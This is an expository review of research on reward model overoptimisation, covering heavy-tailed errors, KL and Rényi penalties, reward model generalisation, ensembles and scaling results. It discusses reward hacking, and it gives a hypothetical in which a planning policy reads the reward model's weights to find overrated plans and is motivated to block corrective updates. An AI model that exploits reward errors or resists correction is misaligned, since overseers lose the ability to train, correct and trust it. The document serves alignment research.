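Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. They find that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

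Their central proof uses a simple change to the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these outputs contributes more than t to the average, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / P(U > t)).

Suppose c is 10 and the tail is heavy, with P(U > t) = 1/t³. The change requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at a threshold of a million, and the score rises by at least 10 points in both cases. If the tail is light, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

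If the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly affect its average. The new policy then has an enormous average score but is no better than the starting policy, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but it leaves two gaps in the sceptics' case. It proves that such policies exist, not that training will find them, and it predicts a lack of improvement, which is milder than the name suggests.

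Another of their theorems supports the optimistic view. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, that quality has no upper limit, and that the score has a continuous distribution. Then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. Under these conditions, a reward model can make errors on any number of outputs and still be safe to optimise against.

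Kwa and colleagues also tested whether scores from real reward models have light tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens with two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

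They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced the sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be about 0.02 higher.

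This supports the optimistic view, but the evidence is limited. The tests covered two reward models, neither recent, and the search could reach only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. They inferred that the errors have light tails because it would be unusual for heavy-tailed errors to produce light-tailed scores.

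The independence condition is a bigger problem. Light tails and independent errors together would rule out overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, so outputs with a large positive error also tend to be bad.

They give an example of how much this matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Scores for outputs of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are correct. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. But a score of 6 or more comes from a middling output about a million times as often as from one whose quality is really that high, because such outputs are so rare. However high the score, the average quality stays below 1.

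The earlier illustration violates independence in the same way, since the large errors all fall on rare bad outputs. Capping the score wouldn't help, because a bad output could still score highest. For pretraining to make strong optimisation safe by this route, it has to make the errors independent of output quality, so that the outputs a reward model overrates are no worse than the rest.

Developers can also change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. The order-2 version averages the ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, then takes the logarithm. KL takes the logarithm of each ratio before averaging, which reduces the effect of rare but huge ratios.

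In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 at a threshold of 1,000 to 18.4 at a threshold of a million, whereas the KL divergence for the same trick falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the attainable score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments with heavy-tailed scores and with attacks on the reward model, it also kept the score closer to the gold reward than KL did.

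Huang and colleagues propose a related penalty for sampling. Their method makes an output's probability rise in proportion to its score above a cutoff, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of draws grows, so the damage that drawing more samples does in best-of-n doesn't occur with every way of using an imperfect score.

Some loss is unavoidable, though. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a quarter of √(C × mean squared error), where C measures how strongly the better policy favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. If the better policy always writes one excellent plan that the starting policy writes once in a million attempts, C is a million. Even a root-mean-square error of 0.001 then allows a shortfall of a quarter of the reward scale. The guarantees are therefore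 weakest for novel plans, which are the ones optimists most want to rely on.

### Jenner's planner

The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner argues the sceptics' case while granting the optimists a great deal. He assumes that developers have a perfect training signal, such as flawless human judgement, but that it is too expensive to use at every step, so they train a reward model on it and keep updating that model while they train the policy. He also assumes that the policy has no hidden goals and only tries to get high scores from the reward model. The one remaining flaw is that the reward model is wrong about some off-distribution inputs.

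Jenner is mainly worried about a policy that can plan, or work out which actions would score highly without trying them first. In his example, the policy gains access to the reward model's weights and uses gradient descent to compute which states of the world would score highest. It then looks for actions that would bring those states about. He doesn't expect this exact plan, but uses it to show how thorough the search could be.

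The earlier calculation assumed that the policy finds bad outputs by random sampling. A gradient-based search doesn't necessarily take 100 times as long to find a target that is 100 times rarer, so the 4.6 nats may offer little protection against it.

Jenner compares the result to adjusting an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog. This produces a strange pattern that doesn't look like a photograph of a dog. So many possible inputs are unlike the training data that some of them are likely to score higher than any photograph of a real dog.

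Updating the reward model doesn't solve this problem if carrying out the plan is immediately catastrophic, because the corrective label arrives too late. A policy that predicts the update also has an incentive to prevent it, since the current reward model scores the plan highly and the updated one wouldn't.

Still, Jenner says he wouldn't be shocked if the problem never arose in practice. More powerful models might become robust by default, and he thinks the route Wentworth described is perhaps the most plausible way for this to happen. The reward model would have to generalise very well, because a planner can search the whole input space, including inputs far from the training data. He suspects that a reward model this capable might need to pursue goals of its own, which could make it dangerous. A less demanding possibility is that the highest-scoring states are close enough to good ones.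 His best guess is that developers will have to solve the problem deliberately.

The image analogy is weaker than it looks, because the researchers could change every pixel freely, while a policy has to find a plan that it can write down or carry out. The classifier was also an early one, and Jenner expects future reward models to be much more robust. But the reassuring evidence comes mostly from weak optimisers. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models incapable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models became capable of it.

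### Why training corrects beliefs more readily than values

One alignment researcher gives a more detailed version of the claim that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not wrong preferences. In the example, a model has wrongly learned from its training data to expect the answer to any problem with logarithms to begin with a 2. When it uses a logarithm to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation gives absurd results. A capable model can trace the mistake and correct it, even if no human is watching.

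Suppose the training data accidentally rewarded flattery along with kindness, and the model came to value both. This doesn't make any calculation fail. The model may notice that it likes to flatter people, but it will judge this liking by its present values, which include flattery, so the correction has to come from people. The researcher adds that almost any training task improves a model's general ability, since understanding the world helps with nearly everything, while only carefully designed feedback improves its values.

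The best defence of reward models is that what people value is a fact about the world. A base model that predicts that patients will be pleased when a hospital returns their referrals will also predict those patients' letters and complaints badly, and pretraining will correct the error. A reward model only has to predict human verdicts, and pretraining can teach it much about those verdicts, just as it teaches physics.

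This reply is right about the knowledge in the base model, but not about the link between that knowledge and the score, which still depends on the preference data. If that data leaves the link slightly wrong, the rest of the reward model's knowledge won't correct it.

Reinforcement learning gives the policy feedback at every step on which outputs score highly. When the policy tries an output that the reward model overrates, the high score makes similar outputs more likely. The policy therefore gets better at producing overrated outputs, while the reward model's errors remain until someone labels them.

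## How pretrained reward models judge unfamiliar inputs

Both cases rest on assumptions about how a reward model scores inputs unlike its preference data, even before a policy is optimized against it. Optimists expect the score to follow human concepts that the base model learned, such as harm. But a base model also learns which sentences are likely and what sort of person tends to write them. A score that depends on likelihood or apparent authorship could agree with human judgement on most inputs and still be wrong on the ones that matter. The oldest experiments below used models from 2023 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date, but they show how researchers can distinguish the two kinds of score.

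### Translated and scrambled summaries

The simplest test is to change the form of familiar comparisons. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied an open reward model trained to rank English summaries. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and counted how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary people had preferred.

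| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

When everything was translated, the reward model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. LeVine and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many languages led the base model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, though they didn't test this. The translation program may have caused some of the loss, since a clumsy translation can hide what made one summary better.

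The calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence (the probability it gives to the summary it prefers) and its accuracy. If the reward model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87% on English summaries and 86% on translated ones, so a developer monitoring confidence would have had almost no warning that accuracy had fallen by more than six points.

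LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. Light scrambling of the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. Heavy scrambling reduced both, and calibration became better than on the original text, although it is unclear whether the human labels still apply to text that garbled. Millidge argues that a judge can be cautious about whatever it is uncertain about. For that to work, the judge must also be uncertain about text that is only slightly strange, because a policy trained to write fluently rarely produces gibberish.

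Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced all of the original text with random words, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected. The model could no longer compare the summaries with the original text, so much of its accuracy must have come from the summaries alone. Qualities such as fluency may be enough to rank most pairs of summaries, but judging the hospital's referral plan requires facts about the hospital.

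### What carries over from one task to another

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test. They fine-tuned reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of tasks. Their main base model was Meta's LLaMA-30B, which has about 30 billion parameters.

Some of the combinations paired tasks that have little in common. A reward model fine-tuned on Python programming problems picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. Another, fine-tuned on easy pattern puzzles, reached 75% on much harder ones. These results appear to strongly support the optimists' premise that preference data only has to point to a concept the base model already has.

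Other combinations tested instruction-following separately from qualities that usually accompany it, such as accuracy. One type of test question asks for something simple, such as the name of an animal that barks, and says not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. Reward models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often preferred the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones, and they favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

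Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour personas that resemble internet text. Most people on the internet would take the $100, and most who answer questions are trying to be right. On ordinary tasks, favouring such a persona leads to the same verdicts as favouring instruction-following, so we can't tell from the successes on history questions which of the two the reward models had learned. The invented reward model B, which scored plans by their prose, had the same problem.

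Clymer and colleagues compared the fine-tuned reward model with a simple rule that always picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more likely under the base model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test pairs but picked the correct response on only 66%, so perplexity predicted its choices better than correctness did.

This is puzzling, because a new scalar head starts with random weights and has no built-in leaning towards likely text. If the developers swapped all the labels, the reward model would learn the opposite preferences. Clymer and colleagues considered several explanations:

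- The same questions might be hard for both the reward model and the rule. But fine-tuning directly on the test tasks gave high accuracy on most of them, so the base model was usually capable of answering.
- Likely responses were usually the right ones in the training data, so the reward model might have learned likelihood as a shortcut. In that case, the reward model and the rule should share more mistakes where the shortcut had worked better in training. The correlation was only 0.2.
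- Features that are common in pretraining text might be easier for fine-tuning to pick up. Clymer and colleagues favour this idea but describe their evidence for it as weak.

If the last explanation is right, pretraining does help determine which of the many scoring functions that fit the labels a reward model learns, as optimists hope. But it favours what is common in human writing, which is different from what people would approve of on reflection. The referral plan would benefit from this because hospital managers have written many documents about referral quality standards.

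As models grew from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose on the tasks that were merely different, but not, on average, on those designed to reveal whether a model had learned the wrong lesson. The larger reward models also shared more of their mistakes with the perplexity rule. However, a tenfold range is narrow, and the largest model is small by current standards.

Clymer and colleagues also looked inside the network for the concept of following instructions. They tested several methods that find a direction in the network's activations separating good responses from bad ones, then score new responses by how far they lie along it. On the 15 hardest combinations, the best of these methods beat the perplexity rule by 12 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning beat it by 4. Full use of the model's abilities would have beaten it by 48. When training and test data came from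 the same task, fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% compared with 86% for the internal method. The concept was therefore at least partly present in the network, but fine-tuning was worse at finding it despite fitting familiar data better. Even the best internal method scored close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 combinations.

### Protecting the base model during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning might fail on unfamiliar tasks because it damages what the base model knew. The new scalar head starts out random, and training can bend the rest of the network to suit it. In 2024, Yang, Ding and colleagues, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a way to prevent this. They kept the base model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, alongside the scalar head. Both read the same internal state, and training minimises

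(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss,

where α sets the balance between the two. In the simplest version, the text loss is low when the network predicts the words of the preferred response well. Fine-tuning that destroyed the network's ability to write would raise it.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on unfamiliar pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

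| Reward model | Familiar pairs, 400,000 labels | Unfamiliar pairs, 400,000 labels | Familiar pairs, 40,000 labels | Unfamiliar pairs, 40,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model frozen, only the head trained | 63.8% | 66.4% | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary reward models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 71.5% | 78.7% |

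With 400,000 labels, the text loss added about one point on familiar pairs and more than six on unfamiliar ones. A model trained with the text loss on a tenth of the labels still did better on unfamiliar pairs than an ordinarily fine-tuned model did with all of them. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning lost something in the base model that was useful for judging unfamiliar pairs. The gain on a second unfamiliar test was smaller, from 71.2% to 73.4%. Yang and colleagues also note that the text loss discourages overfitting to accidental features of the labels, so preserved knowledge may not account for the whole improvement.

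For a model of this size, the frozen model's result counts against a simpler version of the optimists' view, that pretraining already captures human preferences and a scalar head only has to extract them. Millidge pointed out that adding a scalar head is often enough to make a usable reward model, but developers usually fine-tune the rest of the network as well. When Yang and colleagues trained only the head, accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs was seven to eight points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000 labels.

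On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, the text loss raised the average score from 68.2 to 78.3 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model trained with 40,000 labels. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. On the hardest chat comparisons, accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 52.4%, which is hardly better than guessing.

An 8-billion-parameter version trained on far more preference data averaged 87.0, compared with 85.9 for GPT-4 used as a judge. The reward model's higher average hid a weakness on the hard chat comparisons, where it scored 67.8% and GPT-4 scored 74.3%. These scores are from 2024 and are little guide to how current models would rank.

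### Scoring after written reasoning

A scalar head has to produce its score in a single pass, whereas a judge can reason in writing first. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for value models. These resemble reward models, but they read a half-finished solution and predict how likely the policy is to reach the right answer. Their predictions can be checked against how often the policy succeeds, without human preferences. The comparison still matters for plans, because a reward model can't judge a plan well unless it can predict what would happen next.

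Shan and colleagues built both kinds of value model on open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The generative kind wrote out its reasoning and then gave a whole number from 0 to 10. To find the true value of each partial solution, they had the policy finish it several times and counted the successes.

The scalar models had about the same error at every size, and their error varied a good deal between training runs that differed only in random seed. The generative models were more accurate at every size, improved as they grew and varied less. Their advantage was also larger on problems unlike those in training:

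| Test problems | Difference from training | Scalar error | Generative error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | none | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | high | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The errors are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't rise steadily with distance from the training data, probably partly because the policy is more predictable on some problems than on others. If a policy nearly always fails on very hard problems, a value model that always predicts failure will have a small error. The percentage reduction is therefore a better guide than the errors themselves.

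Shan and colleagues explain the difference with complexity theory. A single pass through a network allows a fixed number of sequential steps, and some value functions probably need more. Writing out the reasoning adds many sequential steps, while making the network larger adds few. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the generative models also learned from reasoning examples written by GPT-5, a much larger model, and were trained in a different way.

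GPT-5's performance is a reason not to rely on broad knowledge alone. Given written instructions and some information about the policy, it had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task. GPT-5 surely had more mathematical knowledge, but it lacked information about what this policy tended to get wrong. A judge of the referral plan could likewise have broad medical knowledge and still mispredict how the local family doctors would respond to a longer form.

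There is less evidence that written reasoning gives the same advantage in predicting human preferences. On the benchmark of software agents' plans described earlier, the best judge and the best scalar reward model scored within a point of each other.

### When selection begins

Most of these tests used responses that nobody had selected for their high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues studied what happens when responses are selected that way. They pretrained T5, a text model from Google, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and determined which sample of one large web collection it learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

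On familiar data, the 25 reward models were similarly accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points on every task. Eisenstein and colleagues then gave pairs of reward models the same 16 responses and recorded how often both scored the same response highest. By chance, they would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
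|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 57% | 40% |
| Chat | 220 million | 62% | 41% |
| Chat | 770 million | 58% | 41% |
| Chat | 3 billion | 55% | 44% |

Reward models pretrained with different seeds chose different responses more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. This is underspecification, in which models that agree on familiar data disagree on unfamiliar data because training did not determine how they judge it.

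The result fits poorly with Wentworth's claim that many different networks should learn the same concepts. These five networks had the same design and learned from samples of the same text, so if shared concepts determined their scores, they should have agreed much more often. They did agree far more often than chance. T5 may have been too small to learn the concepts cleanly, but the larger models showed no clear trend towards agreement.

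Disagreement would be harmless if several of the 16 responses were about equally good. To check this, Eisenstein and colleagues scored each chosen response with the other reward models. At 3 billion parameters, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points on the reward model used to choose them. The gain was 1.96 points on reward models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 points, or 76% of the original gain, on those with different pretraining seeds. This gap did not disappear as the models grew. The percentage for different pretraining seeds was 80% at 220 million parameters and 74% at 770 million, and in chat it rose only slightly with size, from 78% to 81%.

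The 76% was also roughly the same for the best of two summaries as for the best of 64. A constant discount matches the formula for regressional Goodhart, under which more selection still helps. These figures therefore show no sign of a collapse in quality up to 64 draws. They could understate the problem, however, because they wouldn't reflect an error that all the reward models share.

The longer reinforcement learning continued, the more the reward models disagreed about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Each policy was specialising in summaries that its own reward model scored highly.

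Combining reward models that make different mistakes should cancel out some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. Each prompt's scores carry an arbitrary constant, so they made the members' scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that kept the scores for each pair centred near zero. They compared the best of 64 summaries with the starting policy's summaries, using a larger T5 reward model to decide which was better. Summaries picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90.0% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Ensembles with varied pretraining also made overoptimisation rarer under reinforcement learning.

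Ensembles of reward models did not prevent reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning on the chat data, about half of the policy's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the policy learned to write short summaries and leave out the numbers. Every member rewarded these habits, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalise.

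The annotators' choices don't obviously explain the networks' bias toward lists, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The bias may come from something the networks learned in pretraining, such as an association between lists and careful answers, or from some other quality that lists share with preferred answers. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because all five networks learned from the same web collection. Either way, several reward models can make the same error on an unfamiliar output.

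Success is also harder to measure when the evaluator shares the reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more overoptimisation with a judge built on Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, than with a large T5 reward model trained on the same labels as the reward models under test.

The same concern applies to Yang and colleagues' selection experiments. They drew up to 405 responses per prompt, used the reward models to choose among them, and scored the chosen responses with a gold reward. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, responses chosen by reward models trained with the text loss reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those chosen by ordinary reward models. But the gold reward came from another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so any error that it shared with the reward models from Mistral's pretraining would have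 counted as correct.

### Searching every one-word answer

Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the random seed used in pretraining, whereas *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares base models from different companies. It uses exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This guarantees finding the highest-scoring single-token answer.

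The study covered ten reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, that ranked between 3rd and 40th on RewardBench in September 2025. The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest, and sorted the answers with word lists compiled by psychologists. The lists included words about agency (the pursuit of one's own goals), such as "freedom" and "success", and words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends".

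Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher for the positive questions than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In an earlier study of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the other to forms of "Freedom".

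Neither answer is wrong, so these results don't measure the size of the off-distribution region. But a high rank on RewardBench did not indicate which values a reward model favoured.

The researchers traced the difference back to the base models. Even before any preference training, Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. To compare the two across the whole vocabulary, they used the known solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which optimisation multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its score. With this solution, they could treat any two models as the start and end of such training and work out the score it implies for each token. That score is proportional to log q − log p, where p is the token's probability under the starting model and q is its probability under the final one.

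The raw difference is misleading for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion. The difference in logarithms is 6.9, although nobody would ever see the token. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p).

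This score is practically zero for the meaningless token. It is 0.63 for a token whose probability is 0.1 in one model and 0.6 in the other. With small versions of Gemma and Llama as the first and second models, "Freedom" had the highest score in the whole shared vocabulary. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

"Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size. Those models had all had their makers' instruction training, which could have contributed, but the small models also differed in their preferences for agency and communion words before that training. Judgments of what is best evidently did not converge as models grew, which fits Wentworth's doubt that values are natural abstractions in the way trees are.

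### How much preference data it takes

The researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3B and Gemma 2B with identical data and settings to see how far preference data can override the base model. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed until about a third of the way through training but never closed. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap, and the source of the data mattered little.

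That is far more than the few hundred labels in the optimists' calculation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because few of those pairs can have required a choice between freedom and love. A much smaller set of pairs that directly compared the two might have worked. But developers would have to know about the difference before collecting such pairs, and nobody knows how many other differences there are.

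Even 100,000 pairs weren't always enough. In a further experiment, a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between Qwen and the others did not narrow during training with the 77,000 pairs, and it remained with 106,000 pairs from the other source, the largest amount the researchers tried. More data might close the gap.

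The search also found bad answers. Early in training, the five highest-scoring tokens for the Qwen-based reward model were "Instruction", "Giving", "Learning", "Information" and "Understanding". By the end, they included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word found in the legal notices of many computer programs. The Llama-based reward model's final top five included "groot" and ".SUCCESS", neither of which had been there early on. The Gemma-based model's top tokens, such as "Wonder" and "Possibility", remained sensible.

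These examples support the sceptics' premise that some overrated outputs score very high. The set of possible answers was small enough to search completely, and two of the three reward models ranked an overrated answer near the very top. The examples also suggest that fine-tuning can make judgements of unfamiliar inputs worse, as Yang and colleagues feared, since the answers that scored highest early in fine-tuning made more sense than those that scored highest at the end. But the reward models were small, and a policy that writes normal prose would hardly ever give a fragment of a legal notice as its whole answer.

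One-word answers are also far simpler than plans. The same group's earlier study used an approximate search to find high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens. These followed the same broad patterns, but nobody can search all possible plans this way.

### Does protecting knowledge also protect bias?

Three of the ten reward models in the study came from Yang and colleagues. Their Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed markedly over agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs, about six times as many as had reduced the difference in the researchers' own runs. The researchers suggest that the text loss, despite its benefits, may be responsible because it preserves what the base model learned. They did not test this, and they say doing so would take more targeted experiments.

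The suggestion is plausible. A base model learns both its concept of honesty and its tendency to call love the greatest thing from text, and a loss that protects the network's ability to write can't keep one and discard the other. But the simplest text loss might also have the opposite effect, because it trains the network to predict the preferred responses in the preference data, and two base models that learn to predict the same responses might become more alike.

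The existing comparison doesn't show which possibility is right, because Yang and colleagues' reward models differed from the others in their data and training procedure as well as in the text loss. A direct test would be to train Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on the same pairs with several values of α, including zero, and measure accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and the gap between agency and communion at each value. If accuracy rose while the gap stayed the same, the text loss would not be the cause of the gap. If both rose, developers who wanted the extra accuracy would also need preference data to correct the biases that came with it.

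## Whether better judges withstand more optimisation

If pretraining helps as optimists expect, a better reward model should delay overoptimisation. Researchers test this by optimising a policy against a reward model and noting where true quality starts to fall. Most of the evidence comes from comparing large reward models with small ones, because developers release pretrained models in several sizes but seldom in versions trained on a wider or narrower range of text.

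### Where true quality peaks

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such measurements in 2022. They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

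The gain in gold reward, R, turned out to depend on how far the policy had moved. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β can differ between methods and between reward models. α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

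The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. Past the peak, the gain shrinks until it reaches zero, at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before optimisation.

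The next table uses invented values of α and β to show what a one-fifth reduction in β achieves.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.10 | 55 | 0.74 | 403 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.08 | 245 | 1.25 | 1,808 |

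For best-of-n, the reduction moves the peak from about 150 draws to about 1,400. For reinforcement learning, it multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 4.5. Because divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, the policy takes about twice as many steps to reach the peak. In both cases, the policy improves more before reaching the peak, which would disappear only if β were zero.

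In the experiments, β fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the reward model's size. If this trend continued, β would reach zero and overoptimisation would vanish at some finite size. But the trend could also level off first, and we can't tell which from reward models of at most 3 billion parameters.

More preference data raised the gold reward as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and extra passes through the same data didn't help. Larger models improved faster above this threshold, but their threshold wasn't much lower. This is some evidence against the idea that a model with the right concepts needs only a few labels to pick one out. However, Gao and colleagues say the result contradicts other findings within OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up.

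"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tests a KL penalty. The penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, so it didn't raise the peak, though the paper notes that other training settings might give a different result.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

A larger policy did not appear to exploit a reward model's errors sooner in experiments by Gao and colleagues. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also similar. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its responses were better to begin with.

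One explanation they offer is that this kind of training mostly reweights responses the policy could already produce. A larger policy would then start from a better mix of responses but wouldn't search any harder for errors.

These results are encouraging for anyone who has to use a smaller reward model to supervise a policy, but they come from two policy sizes, both in the GPT-3 family from 2020. A policy that can work out what a reward model overrates, like the one in Jenner's example, might search much harder than its drift from the starting policy would suggest.

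### A second reward model as a check

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested robustness without a gold model. They split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored the policies' responses with the second. If a policy learned to exploit errors specific to the first model, its score from that model would keep rising while its score from the second lagged behind.

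The two reward models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores on average than the second, so the scores became less trustworthy as optimisation raised them. Larger reward models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust than smaller ones.

Gao and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues enlarged the policy along with the reward model, so it is unclear which change caused the robustness. The policy seems a less likely cause, because results were similar when Bai and colleagues varied only the policy's size and kept the reward models at 52 billion parameters.

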